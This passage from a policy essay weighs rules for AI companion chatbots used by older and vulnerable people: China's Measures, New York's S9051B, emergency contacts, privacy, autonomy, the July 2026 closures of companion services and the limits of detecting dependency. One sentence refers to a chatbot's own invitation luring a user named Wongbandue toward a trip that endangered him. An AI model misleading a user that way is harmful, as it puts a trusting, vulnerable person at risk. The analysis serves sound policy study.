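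China's emergency contact rule comes closest to replacing the carer, but it only covers emergencies. A resident fetching milk for a robot is not obviously in danger until she falls, and neither is a man discussing a trip to New York. Wongbandue's family already knew he was leaving and could not stop him. An earlier call might have given them more time, but the software would have had to recognise that the chatbot's own invitation was the danger.

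The people most likely to rely on a companion may have nobody to name as an emergency contact. The Osaka nursing-home resident who took the loss of her robot hardest, for example, had no relatives. For someone without relatives who lives alone, a company might need to arrange a contact with a local welfare service, as Hyodol's operators do in South Korea.

Care homes could avoid much of this problem by treating language-model companions like any other companion robot. Staff could introduce the device, stay for the first few conversations and record any refusals. The laws described here don't require this. A New York care home that gives residents a chatbot might count as an operator under S9051B, but the law would mainly require it to verify that its residents are over 18.

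### Privacy

To spot a user in trouble, a company has to monitor what she writes or says. The Chinese draft explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence while protecting their privacy. The final text drops the assessment requirement, but providers must still identify safety risks promptly. They also may not give conversations to third parties without consent unless a law provides otherwise.

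A carer also learns private things about a resident, but she does so while helping, and the resident can usually see her there. A companion app's monitoring is invisible and covers everything the user tells it. If the monitoring leads to a call to the user's daughter, the daughter may find out what her mother has been saying about her.

Counting minutes is less intrusive than reading conversations and would be enough for a time reminder, but it would not reveal a dangerous false belief. One compromise would be to let users decide, while they still can, whom the company may call and what it may tell that person. This resembles the advance directives that clinicians favoured for assistive technology, but it would probably work better, because someone who already uses a companion knows what she has been telling it.

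### Adults who want a companion

Many adults would resent a rule limiting how much they talk to a chatbot or how fond of it they become. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with the laws of New York and California. Xin describes an American approach in which users choose what kind of artificial intimacy they want and accept the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their place among other people.

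The American approach makes sense for a healthy adult, but much less for someone who can't understand the choice. Old age is a bad test of who needs protection, though, because a man of 58 with early dementia may need far more than a retired judge of 80. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and propose adding users' mental condition.

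That would be fairer but hard to do well. A phone can check a user's age from an identity card, but no card shows whether she can still tell a chatbot from a person. Asking every user for a diagnosis would be intrusive, and many people with dementia don't have one. A diagnosis also wouldn't be enough, because a person may be able to make some decisions and not others.

The autonomy objection also applies more to some safeguards than others. An easy exit gives users more control, and a time reminder interrupts them for a few seconds. Closing a service removes the choice altogether, as happened to many Chinese users in July 2026.

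On the day the Measures took effect, Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, closed the services in which users had built their own companions. Just Security reports that they had given ten days' notice. Doubao alone had about 345 million monthly users in March, though only some of them had made a companion. Some people mourned characters modelled on dead relatives or partners, and others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years. Some parents were relieved by the closures.

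The Measures did not order these closures but left companies to judge what counted as continuing emotional interaction. The largest companies removed the riskiest feature, while smaller apps kept theirs. Rules meant to prevent dependency thus led to sudden losses like those that had distressed some older people in Osaka. A required notice period of a few months would have given people time to adjust. The Measures do entitle users to copy their conversations, so some could at least keep a record of them.

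### Can software detect dependency?

Providers can warn users about overdependence only if they can recognise it. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that the draft's provisions would be extremely difficult to put into practice. Under the final text, providers should warn users in whom they "discover" signs of dependence, but the text does not define those signs, so a company that looks less carefully will find fewer users to warn. Just Security adds that the mandatory safety assessment does not score dependence as a separate category.

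Hours of use are a poor guide to dependency, though they are the easiest thing to measure. The Hyodol users who started the most conversations had the largest fall in depression, and among older people in Guangzhou, using AI for company and depending on it had opposite associations with loneliness. A housebound woman who chats for three hours may have nobody else to talk to that day, while someone who chats for forty minutes may be skipping dinner with her husband to do it.

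A user's messages could help reveal dependency, especially if she says that she has cancelled plans or can't cope without the app. But the app cannot detect that she missed dinner, and it has no record of how she copes without it unless she comes back and describes it.

Even a fairly accurate detector of dependency would make many mistakes. Suppose that 5% of a million users are dependent, and that the software correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 40,000 dependent users and 95,000 others, so only about three in ten of the people flagged would be dependent. That may be acceptable if flagged users just get a polite message. But if a relative gets a phone call instead, 95,000 families would be worried for no reason, and the families of 10,000 dependent users would get no call.

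Companies could test whether the safeguards work. A care-home trial needs dozens of homes and months of staff time, whereas an app can randomly assign users to see a reminder after one hour, after two hours or not at all. Some weeks later, the company could ask all of them how lonely they are and how often they see other people. Regulators could add such a test to the safety assessment that China already requires before a service launches and again when it reaches a million registered users.
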